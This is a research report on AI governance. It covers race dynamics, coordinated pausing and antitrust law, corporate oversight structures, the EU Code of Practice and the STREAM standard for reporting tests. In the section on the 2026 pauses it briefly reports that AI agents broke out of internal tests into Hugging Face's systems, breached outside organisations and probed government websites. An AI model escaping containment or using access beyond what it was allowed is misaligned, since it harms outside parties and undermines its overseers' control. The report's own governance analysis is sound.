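If B takes care, A gets 6 by taking care and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by taking care and 4 by rushing. Whatever B does, A does better by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 4, although each would get 6 if both took care. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem, in which parties acting in their own interest reach a result that is worse for all of them.

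A fine for rushing can make taking care a company's best choice, depending on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the fine is 5, and rushing gains a company 2 if its rival takes care and 3 if its rival rushes. If the chance of getting caught is below 40%, the expected fine is less than 2, so rushing is still best whatever the rival does. Above 60%, the expected fine is more than 3, so taking care is best whatever the rival does. Between 40% and 60%, a company should take care only if it expects its rival to do the same.

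Monitoring can help even without a fine. If each company can immediately see what the other is doing, then when one starts to rush, the other will too, and the first company's 8 will soon become a 4. Neither then has much to gain by rushing first.

Real competitors are rarely evenly matched. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute that models a race between a leader and a laggard. In one of its four cases, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have that effect. If the model is right, American companies that want China to slow down too should put more effort into sharing evidence of danger.

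### GCRI's primer

In *Collective action on artificial intelligence*, de Neufville and Baum (2021) explained the social science of collective action problems to readers from other fields. They had found plenty of writing on cooperation in AI, but little of it drew on that science.

Their main distinction is between situations where individual and collective interests diverge, as in the table, and situations where these interests converge. For example, two developers who want their software to work together mainly need to settle on the same technical platform. Once they have, neither gains by switching.

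The difficulty also depends on what the parties are trying to provide. A good is excludable if its owner can keep people from using it, and rivalrous if one person's use leaves less for others. De Neufville (2021) explains in his own summary of *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* that interests are typically easiest to align when a good is excludable and not rivalrous. Online software is an example, because the seller can charge every user and never runs out. Protection from an AI disaster is not excludable, because even a careless company benefits from its rivals' caution.

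A third factor is how many parties have to act. One developer could invent a safety method and publish it for everyone. But if a single careless developer could cause a disaster, all of them have to be careful.

De Neufville and Baum argued that an AI race can bring useful systems sooner but becomes dangerous when a developer's interest in speed conflicts with the public's interest in safety. They reviewed research on near-term races, especially military ones, and on long-term races to build AGI.

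They grouped the solutions into three families. Government regulation could impose the fine in the example above. Private markets could reward caution, for instance if business customers paid more for a well-tested model. Under community self-organisation, developers would write and enforce their own rules. GCRI's *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the paper, recommends a mix, because no single family is likely to solve every problem.

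The third family is closest to the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, which GCRI had promised in its January 2020 call to apply. Ostrom studied communities that shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. She found that many had preserved them by making their own rules, monitoring one another and punishing rule-breakers. Her research suggests that AI developers could cooperate without waiting for a government. But they would find it much harder to monitor one another than fishers who can see their neighbours' boats, because a data centre training a new model looks from outside like one answering customers' questions.

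There is no good evidence that outsiders who answered GCRI's call contributed to the paper, although five had expressed interest in the project. Both authors were on GCRI's staff, and GCRI named no outside contributors when it announced the paper to supporters. GCRI said that some participants in the 2020 programme made significant contributions to its AI projects, but did not say which projects.

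The paper's influence on developers is almost impossible to trace. A primer explains concepts rather than proposing something a company could adopt, so there is no distinctive clause to look for in later documents.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) is much more specific. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

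1. Evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses further training of it, pauses the development and release of similar models, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and also pause work on similar models.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
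5. Developers resume only when they reach certain safety thresholds.

Suppose a test shows that company A's new model can plan a serious cyberattack. With only the first two steps, A would stop and B could overtake it, leaving A with a payoff of 1 in the table. The third step makes B stop too. It also gives A less reason to hide the failed test, because reporting it no longer lets B take the lead. The weak point is the word "similar", because B has a strong incentive to argue that its model is different. Someone therefore needs the authority to decide whether it is.

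Alaga and Schuett described four versions, which differ in what binds the developers. Felstead, a legal scholar at the Center for Law & AI Risk, assessed each under American antitrust law.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure only | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract to have models tested, report failures to each other and pause | High |
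| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tests all the models and tells every developer when one fails | Lower than for a direct agreement, but real |
| Pausing requirements | A law or regulation | None |

The risk comes from section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against their harms. But they normally treat an agreement to limit output as illegal in itself, whatever the reasons for it, and a joint pause is an agreement to stop producing something.

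A good reason for pausing might not protect AI developers even if a court agreed to hear it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead cites an engineers' association that banned competitive bidding on the ground that cheap engineering endangered the public, a defence the Supreme Court rejected. He thinks a court might be more receptive to a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the danger is catastrophic and falls on people who never bought the product. A company's lawyers would still have to plan for years of litigation, triple damages, and lawsuits by states that need not follow federal policy.

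The more effective an agreement between developers to pause would be, the stronger the antitrust objection to it. Voluntary pausing barely changes developers' incentives, because public pressure is a small and uncertain penalty. A contract would change them more, but the promises, notifications and checks that made it effective would also prove that the companies had an agreement. If a court found the contract illegal, it would not enforce it, and developers could break it without a contractual penalty. Only a law provides a penalty without the antitrust risk, and developers can't pass one themselves.

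### What developers did together before 2026

Developers had cooperated in less demanding ways. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members include Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic also ran their own safety tests on each other's models. These tests resembled the first step of coordinated pausing, but the models were already public and neither company had promised to pause if a model failed.

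In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all developers to stop their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. Felstead thinks this is because none could be confident that the others would pause too.

### The calls and pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on AI systems that could design their own successors. The company wanted the world to have the option of a slowdown, and expected to slow or pause its own work if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI instead argued that week that democratic governments should decide the rules, rather than companies acting alone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

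In July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise it, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed. Among other signatories, John Schulman of Thinking Machines hoped that companies would design the tools before the government stepped in, while Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good.

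The first pauses followed security failures. In July OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the systems of the model host Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Anthropic, whose models had also breached outside organisations during tests, paused some higher-risk training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). In September OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported.

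On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress across the industry. It proposed embedded outside evaluators, an antitrust waiver so that developers in democratic countries could agree on limits to the pace of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with China. Within nine hours, the four biggest American developers had all endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

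Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had caused the delay. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Amodei also wanted a law requiring every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Within hours, OpenAI's leaders issued a separate statement proposing flexible limits on how far AI could surpass humans.

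### Was any pause joint?

None of these pauses was joint. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work in August, but each was dealing with its own failures, and neither made its pause depend on the other's. The November delay involved only Anthropic.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been discussing a common safety standards body before Amodei's September essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. By late September they reportedly planned a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the private body that oversees American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the companies needed no antitrust waiver for their discussions, which appeared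 to concern safety rather than a wider agreement to slow down.

Four consumers nevertheless sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. Those statements are weak evidence of a secret pact, because executives can publicly support the same idea without agreeing to act on it. But the lawsuit does show that the antitrust objection was more than theoretical, since just talking about a joint pause was enough to get the companies sued.

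Congress was considering a narrow antitrust exemption that would let developers share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to take their data. This could help with the notification in Alaga and Schuett's third step, but as Asianet Newsable describes it, the exemption would not cover an agreement to pause. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) dismiss the industry's request for an antitrust exemption as a ruse.

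The companies also might not want a joint pause even if it were legal. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. His answer matters because the payoff table assumes that both companies prefer mutual caution to a race. If Anthropic would rather keep building even when its rivals stop, better monitoring won't produce a pause, and only a penalty might.

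### Two explanations

One explanation is that researchers had prepared options that developers and lawmakers could use when they needed them. Both papers appeared years before the events of 2026, which fits this explanation. The ideas also partly match. Anthropic wrote in June that a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides. Alaga and Schuett had offered an answer to each, with a failed test to start the pause, a safety threshold to end it and, in one version, a shared auditor to decide. Amodei's November proposal to block models that pass capability thresholds without better safeguards resembles their fourth version, a legal requirement to pause.

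But other parts don't match. The 60-to-90-day wait would apply to every new frontier model, whereas coordinated pausing starts only when a model fails a test. The most distinctive part of the 2023 scheme was that rivals would also stop work on similar models, which a rule blocking one company's dangerous model doesn't necessarily require.

The clearest credit comes from another researcher, Felstead, who in June 2026 called Alaga and Schuett's scheme the "most developed pause proposal" and used it to work out which kinds of pause would be legal. No developer quoted in the coverage of these events credits either paper. GovAI has links to Google DeepMind, where its founder Allan Dafoe works, so its ideas could have reached the company that way, but Google DeepMind was not one of the companies that paused.

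The other explanation is that the two papers played no part. AI companies' own staff had been discussing these ideas for years, so Anthropic did not need a think tank to introduce them. OpenAI had long promised in its charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and her co-authors had described the race as a collective action problem in 2019, two years before GCRI's primer.

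Incidents explain the August and September pauses well. Anthropic's June essay came before the Hugging Face attack, so that incident can't explain it. The reason Anthropic gave was the speed at which AI was taking over the work of building AI. In his September essay, Amodei gave the same acceleration as his first reason for slowing down.

Commercial motives are harder to judge. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive asked for a slower one. The White House adviser David Sacks called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Anthropic announced the delay 11 days after it listed on the stock market. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety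 concerns*.

That rise is poor evidence of a motive. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is scornful of the delay but notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, and that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay to investors in October. Its better criticism is that nobody outside Anthropic can check when the training would have begun. A rival deciding whether to slow down couldn't check this either.

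Anthropic's delay still looks odd given the payoff table, in which no company takes care alone. Most likely, Anthropic lost less by delaying than it would under the table's assumptions. The delay was partly meant to protect the model from theft, which is in the company's own interest, and its existing products stayed on sale. A company doesn't need others to cooperate before it takes a precaution that benefits it overall, so the delay is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would make a larger sacrifice.

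The second explanation accounts for the pauses almost completely. The research may have influenced how some people designed proposals for later pauses, but the evidence is a resemblance and a legal scholar's citation. The rules of the planned standards authority would be a better test of its influence. If they made one developer's failed evaluation a reason for the others to stop, there would be a serious case that Alaga and Schuett influenced the rules, especially if the drafting records cited their paper.

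## Results in corporate governance

The most traceable result of GCRI's open call was a paper on corporate governance, the rules, bodies and pressures that determine how leaders run their companies and answer for what they do. Peter Cihon and Jonas Schuett, who both came to GCRI through its 2020 programme, wrote it with Seth Baum. Baum credited the programme with both contacts in a newsletter announcing the paper.

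The call probably led to the paper, since GCRI had chosen the topic in January 2020 and was looking for people to work on it. It contributed less to the authors' expertise. Cihon, who worked at the software company GitHub, had already written about technical standards for AI. Schuett belonged to the Legal Priorities Project, the research group that later became LawAI.

### A map of nine actors

*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) describes nine types of actor that can influence how a company develops and uses AI. Each type has several ways to do this, and the table gives one for each.

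| Actor | Position | One lever |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Inside | Create an oversight committee |
| Workers | Inside | Sign an open letter against a project |
| Investors | Inside | Vote on shareholder resolutions |
| Partners and competitors | Outside | Use their bargaining power as business customers or suppliers |
| Industry consortia | Outside | Turn best practices into standards |
| Non-profits | Outside | Publish research on a harmful product |
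| The public | Outside | Choose which products to use |
| The media | Outside | Investigate what a company is doing |
| Governments | Outside | Pass binding rules |

Ways of influencing companies often work best in combination. GCRI's paper summary *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (2021) gives the example of Project Maven, in which Google helped the US Department of Defense classify drone video. Workers leaked information about the project to journalists and signed an open letter against it after the stories appeared. Google's management pulled out of the project in 2018. In another case, non-profits published research on police use of facial recognition, which encouraged workers and investors to object. After the protests against racism and police brutality in 2020, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft stopped supplying the technology to police forces.

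The pressure worked in both cases. Cihon, Schuett and Baum did not try to measure how effective each method is, and estimating how often open letters succeed would also require counting the ones that management ignored.

The paper also incorrectly stated that corporate researchers in the United States had published over 50% more AI papers than academics in 2018, as evidence of how important companies were. In October 2021 GCRI announced that academics publish substantially more, but the journal's online version still has the wrong sentence. The mistake doesn't affect the map, and GCRI had a better reason to study companies, since companies ran about half of the projects trying to build AGI.

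The GCRI paper maps actors but gives companies no specific measures to adopt. Schuett's later papers do include such measures, but they draw more on banking than on GCRI's work. His 2023 article on internal audit cites the GCRI paper for its definition of AI.

### Three lines of defence

Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, set out who inside an AI company should be responsible for managing risk. He borrowed a model that banks and many other companies use. It divides the work between three groups:

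- research and product teams, who manage the risks of what they build
- risk and compliance staff, who help those teams and challenge them
- internal auditors, who check whether everyone else is managing risk properly and report to the board of directors.

Suppose a team has built a model that might help criminals attack computer networks. The research lead tests it and adds safeguards. A risk team under a chief risk officer questions whether the tests were hard enough. The internal auditors examine the process instead of the model. They might find that the research team skipped its tests before the last three releases because of deadlines. They would then tell the directors, who would otherwise have heard only the chief executive's version.

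In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence he did find covered only internal audit. For example, a survey of 37 chief auditors at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. The audits may have reassured those managers without reducing the risk itself.

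There are also reasons to expect the model to fail. When several groups are responsible for catching a mistake, each can assume another will catch it. Risk staff may see only what the product teams choose to show them, and may come to share those teams' appetite for risk. Banks have had many scandals despite using the model, although poor implementation could explain some of them.

### Internal auditors and ethics boards

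Schuett (2023) argued for internal auditors in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. New models can have dangerous capabilities that no one expected, so directors can easily have an outdated picture of the risks. Auditors who do not answer to senior management can correct that picture and receive complaints from employees who don't trust their own managers.

An audit function slows a company down, and senior managers may gain control over the auditors who are supposed to check them. Its effectiveness also depends on who does the work. For example, an auditor trained in finance may not recognise a weak test for dangerous capabilities.

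In 2022, the big technology companies already seemed to have internal auditors, but Schuett found no sign that smaller AI developers such as OpenAI had adopted the three lines of defense model. Researchers were still working out the practical details in 2025, when *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* covered how much technical information auditors need, how often they should work, and how a company can protect its secrets while keeping its auditors independent.

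An ethics board is a separate body meant to promote ethical behaviour by a company, and its members often have other jobs. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out five choices for a company that wants one: the board's responsibilities, legal structure, members, way of making decisions and resources. The board might review a model before release, advise the directors or interpret the company's ethical principles.

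Several companies' outside advisory boards have failed. Google closed its external advisory council a week after announcing it because of objections to some of the members. At Axon, which makes Tasers, nine of the board's eleven members resigned when the company announced, without consulting them, plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools. Members could embarrass Axon by resigning, but they had no power to block its plans.

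A company can make an ethics board's decisions binding, as Meta did with its Oversight Board's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. But Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board usually can't force the directors to do anything. If a company already has good internal auditors, an ethics board would also add little to the review of its risk management, because that review takes more time and specialist knowledge than most part-time members have.

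### GovAI's research in 2025

Jonas Schuett has changed his surname to Freund, and GovAI's report for 2025 names him as Jonas Freund, the head of its risk management team. The report links his name to GovAI's page *Jonas Freund*, which still has "schuett" in its web address and lists the papers on ethics boards and the three lines among his publications. The OECD's profile *Jonas Schuett* gives the same post at GovAI and the same universities. He signed a paper as Schuett in May 2025 and another as Freund that October, so a search for either name will miss some of his work.

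#### Compliance reviews

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company follows its own safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposed that developers have an independent reviewer check. Its 14 authors included Schuett and Christoph Winter, the director of LawAI. The reviewer would not judge whether the framework is good enough, which would take a separate "adequacy review".

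The paper describes three levels of ambition for these reviews. At the lowest level, one of the big accounting firms reads documents such as public statements and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place. At the highest level, accountants and AI experts inspect both documents and technical systems every 12 months. The company publishes a summary of the findings and delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

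The lowest level could do more harm than good, because announcing that a review took place sounds reassuring even if the reviewer found serious breaches. The highest level carries a security risk. Homewood and colleagues cite an insider at Amazon Web Services who noticed a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach sensitive data held by the bank Capital One. They suggest limiting which files each reviewer can open and recording what they read.

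Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, had already promised to commission compliance reviews, so neither promise resulted from this paper. Homewood and colleagues had found no practical guidance on how to carry out such reviews, and the paper provided some.

#### Risk relative to competitors

Some safety frameworks let a company lower its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks took competitors' models into account in some way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The wording was vague in some cases.

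The reasoning behind such a clause is that one company's safeguards achieve little if criminals can use another company's model instead. This holds only if the company correctly judges its rival's model and safeguards, about which it may know very little, and if lowering its own safeguards leaves the total risk roughly unchanged.

Accidents often don't meet that last condition, because they increase with the number of users. Suppose an unsafe chatbot causes one serious accident a year for every million people who use it. If a company with 10 million users drops its safeguards, there will be about ten accidents a year. If a rival with 90 million users then does the same, the total will rise to about 100.

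Small increases can also accumulate. If companies take turns accepting 5% more risk than the riskiest model on the market, the risk will be 63% higher after ten rounds. OpenAI's framework has some protection against this, because the company promises to stay more protective than the rival and to announce any change. Williams and colleagues argued that nobody should accept such clauses as best practice without much more analysis and public discussion, but they did not call for a ban.

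### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks of very large-scale harm. The Code of Practice describes one way to do this. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

The European AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the working groups that drafted the Code. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment on three drafts before the final version came out in July 2025. The safety and security chapter covers the models that could pose systemic risks.

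Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy, was a vice-chair of the group on companies' internal risk management and governance. The other vice-chair was Anka Reuel, who had written the ethics board paper with Schuett. LawAI, whose board includes Freund, says Winter gave legal advice on the safety chapter.

LawAI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta publicly refused to sign in July 2025.

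### Proposals and adopted rules

The table compares the researchers' proposals with the Code and with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025.

| Proposal | EU Code | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Divide risk management between product teams, risk staff and auditors (2022) | Close match: signatories assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance of risk | Developers describe their internal governance practices |
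| Internal auditors who report to the directors (2023) | Close match: an internal audit function "or equivalent" | No requirement |
| An ethics board (2023) | Allowed as one form of oversight | No requirement |
| A trusted contact for whistleblowers (2023) | Signatories tell staff about their whistleblower policy every year | Anonymous internal channel, with regular updates to directors |
| Outside reviews of compliance with the safety framework (May 2025) | Companies assess their own compliance, normally every year | No requirement, but false statements about compliance are illegal |
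| Closer scrutiny of safeguards that depend on competitors (October 2025) | Seems to allow comparison with open models for security; unclear for safety | No specific rule |

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Lawmakers revised it to bring it closer to California's law, so it is poor evidence that New York reached the same conclusions independently.

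#### Did the research shape the Code?

The case for influence on the Code is strongest for the three lines model. Schuett's paper appeared two and a half years before the Code, early enough to have influenced it. The Code closely matches the model in separating the managers who own a risk from the people who monitor it and the people who provide assurance to the directors. Schuett also had an unusually direct connection to the relevant working group, because one vice-chair was his colleague and the other had been his co-author.

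But the Code would probably have contained something like this model even without GovAI's work. Schuett took the model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, and European banking regulators had recommended it for years, so anyone writing rules on internal governance in Brussels could have found it without reading a paper about AI. NIST had also suggested it for AI in 2022, though without explaining how to apply it. GovAI's work may have made the model easier to adapt to AI developers.

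The paper on compliance reviews had a good channel to the people drafting the Code, but the final Code didn't match it closely, so access to drafters evidently doesn't guarantee influence over the text. Winter and Marta Ziosi were both co-authors, and Ziosi contributed in a personal capacity while she had a role in the Code. The Code's third draft already recommended that companies assess their own compliance, and Homewood and colleagues cite that draft, so that part was not their idea. The final version didn't require companies to bring in an outside reviewer.

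The paper on competitors came out after both the Code and California's law, so it could not have influenced either.

California's whistleblower channel resembles Schuett's suggestion, but current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had asked for anonymous channels in an open letter in June 2024. LawAI also sent the state's working group comments on whistleblower protection in 2025. The letter and the comments are each more likely to have influenced the channel than two papers in which whistleblowing was a minor theme.

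Some influence may not be publicly visible. GovAI gave companies feedback on their safety frameworks in 2025, and Freund regularly advises AI developers. If a company changed a clause after a private call with him, outsiders would see only the new clause. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind removed a line that had made its adoption of certain protocols depend on what other developers did. The brief on competitors came out a month later, so it can't have caused the change, but earlier conversations might have.

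Signing the Code counts as uptake. The Code would have an effect if, for example, an auditor found that a team had skipped a test and the directors delayed the release until the team ran it.

### Weaker promises

Safety frameworks remained vague after the Code appeared. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. It was also unclear who had the final say or a veto, although the main purpose of the three lines model is to settle who is responsible for what.

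Anthropic's policy shows how a promise can weaken over several versions. In 2023 the company said it might loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

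The previous version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic pledged to pause if it reached a level before adequate safeguards were in place, but it removed that pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, calls this version the most significant update to the policy so far.

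The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Others saw the old pledge as conditional all along. One reader in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* pointed to earlier advice that voluntary commitments should have escape clauses in case a less careful competitor got ahead, but added that Anthropic employees had not described the policy that way in private conversations. The 2024 text did contain an exception for competitors, but that doesn't excuse any employees who described the pledge as firmer than it was.

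Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps most of the procedures that corporate governance researchers care about, with governance commitments similar to the old ones. It also provides for published risk reports, which the company aims to have outside experts review.

*Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes the rules Anthropic adopted in 2024, which required the board of directors to approve any change to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The board and the Trust could therefore have objected to the change, but either they agreed with it or their objections did not prevent it. A compliance review would not have helped, because a company that weakens a promise by the proper procedure is still following its own rules.

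### Can a company body outweigh commercial pressure?

Sceptics argue that an audit team or ethics board will always lose when enough money is at stake, because the company pays its members, controls what they see and can close the body down. The forum post *Most AI governance doesn't govern* scored AI policies on whether they contained enforceable measures against particular risks. No voluntary framework or corporate policy earned the top score for any type of risk. Nearly all of the top scores went to the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act. The scores measure what a policy was meant to do rather than whether it worked, but they fit what happened at Axon.

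The objection is mostly right about decisions that a company's leaders have already made. If the chief executive and directors want to release a model and understand the risks, an internal auditor can do little except resign or go to the press.

Companies also make dangerous mistakes that their leaders did not choose. A team may skip a test to meet a deadline, or a safeguard may stop working after an update. The chief executive would usually want to know, if only because an accident is expensive. Internal auditors are useful in these cases and don't have to overrule anybody.

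Commercial pressure can also favour caution. Google's workers persuaded the company to give up a military contract, partly because AI researchers are hard to replace. Williams and colleagues point out that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

Laws can strengthen these incentives. A developer in California now risks a fine if it makes false statements about following its safety framework, so its directors have a financial reason to find out whether it follows the framework, and an internal auditor can tell them. But a developer can also reduce that risk by weakening its framework, which California's law allows as long as the developer publishes the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

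## Results in safety practice

Internal auditors can check that an AI developer follows its safety procedures, but those procedures are often invented by people who work elsewhere. In a 2020 project on the transfer of safety techniques, GCRI took up the problem of getting outside methods to the teams that build AI.

GCRI found little earlier research to build on in either AI governance or safety science. It had nearly finished its own paper on the subject in 2021, but it is unclear whether GCRI published it.

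### Five places where a method can get stuck

An outside method has to get through five steps before it reliably changes what a developer does:

1. The method has to exist. Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, admitted that researchers lack good ways to understand what AI agents are doing when many of them work together, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).
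2. The developer has to learn of it. Researchers may publish in a journal that none of the company's engineers read.
3. The developer has to be able to use it. The method may need specialists, data or time that a safety team doesn't have just before a release.
4. The developer needs a reason to use it. Extra testing can delay a product, and much of the benefit goes to people who aren't customers.
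5. Outsiders have to be able to check. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released its v3.2 model in December 2025 with a report that mentioned no safety tests before release. It may have run tests and kept quiet about them, as Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* points out.

### STREAM, a checklist for test reports

Most leading developers include safety test results in the report they publish with each major model, but these reports often leave out details that readers need. OpenAI's report on its o3 model, for example, included a test of whether the model could find mistakes in virology procedures. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, but OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single right answer. When the test's designer, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, ran the version that requires finding every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

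In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Two of the eight authors worked at GovAI, two at SecureBio, two at the model evaluator METR and one at Stanford, and the lead author was independent. They started from a checklist by GovAI's Luca Righetti and revised their draft after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies.

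STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat a test is relevant to, how the evaluators built and graded it, how hard they tried to get the model's best performance, the scores, a comparison with human experts or some other baseline, and the conclusions. Meeting the minimum version of a criterion earns half a point, and meeting the fuller version earns a whole point. For instance, a developer gets half a point for publishing one sample question with an answer, and the other half for stating whether the question is typical. Developers can black out anything dangerous, and they can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if an independent body sees the details and vouches for them in the report.

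The STREAM standard covers only how developers report their tests. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless test, so McCaslin and colleagues warn against using STREAM to judge whether a model is safe. But people reading the developer's report could at least see that the test was useless.

#### Do developers follow it?

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) graded three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They combined STREAM's alternative criteria, such as those for human and automatic grading, which left 23 criteria. Each of 16 criteria was partly met by at least one report, and no report met the other seven.

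Scores for individual tests were lower. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one test and 8 of the 22 that applied to another. The best result for any single test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's. All three graders had helped to write STREAM, the standard they were applying, but they invited each company's safety team to object.

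Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, which made the model look much more dangerous. Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test.

All three reports came out before STREAM, so these grades are a baseline and can't show whether anyone adopted it. In its annual report, GovAI claims only that its researchers proposed the standard.

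Someone could test whether STREAM has influenced developers by grading the 2026 reports in the same way, paying most attention to the seven criteria that no report had met. These include sample questions, full details of how testers got the best performance out of the model, and a statement of what results would have changed the developer's conclusion. Improvement on the other 16 criteria might only mean that developers had copied one another. Improvement on these seven would be better evidence that STREAM had some influence, because developers could not have copied them from the reports that Reed and colleagues graded.

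STREAM deals well with the second and third steps of transfer. Company staff helped to shape it, it comes with a three-page template, and a developer can meet many of the criteria in a few sentences. But it does much less to give developers a reason to comply. Reed and colleagues chose companies already among the most open because some others had published too little to grade. A voluntary checklist is most useful to a company that already wants to report its tests properly, and DeepSeek's report on v3.2 included no tests whose reporting STREAM could improve.

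### From test scores to expected deaths

Righetti's bioterrorism model, published in December 2025, is a method for turning a virology score into an estimate of how many people might die, which a government can't get from even a well-reported score alone. He estimates that the yearly risk of a lone-attacker epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, but only if AI both helps attackers with planning and raises the share of science graduates able to make the pathogen by 10 percentage points, for instance from 5% to 15%.

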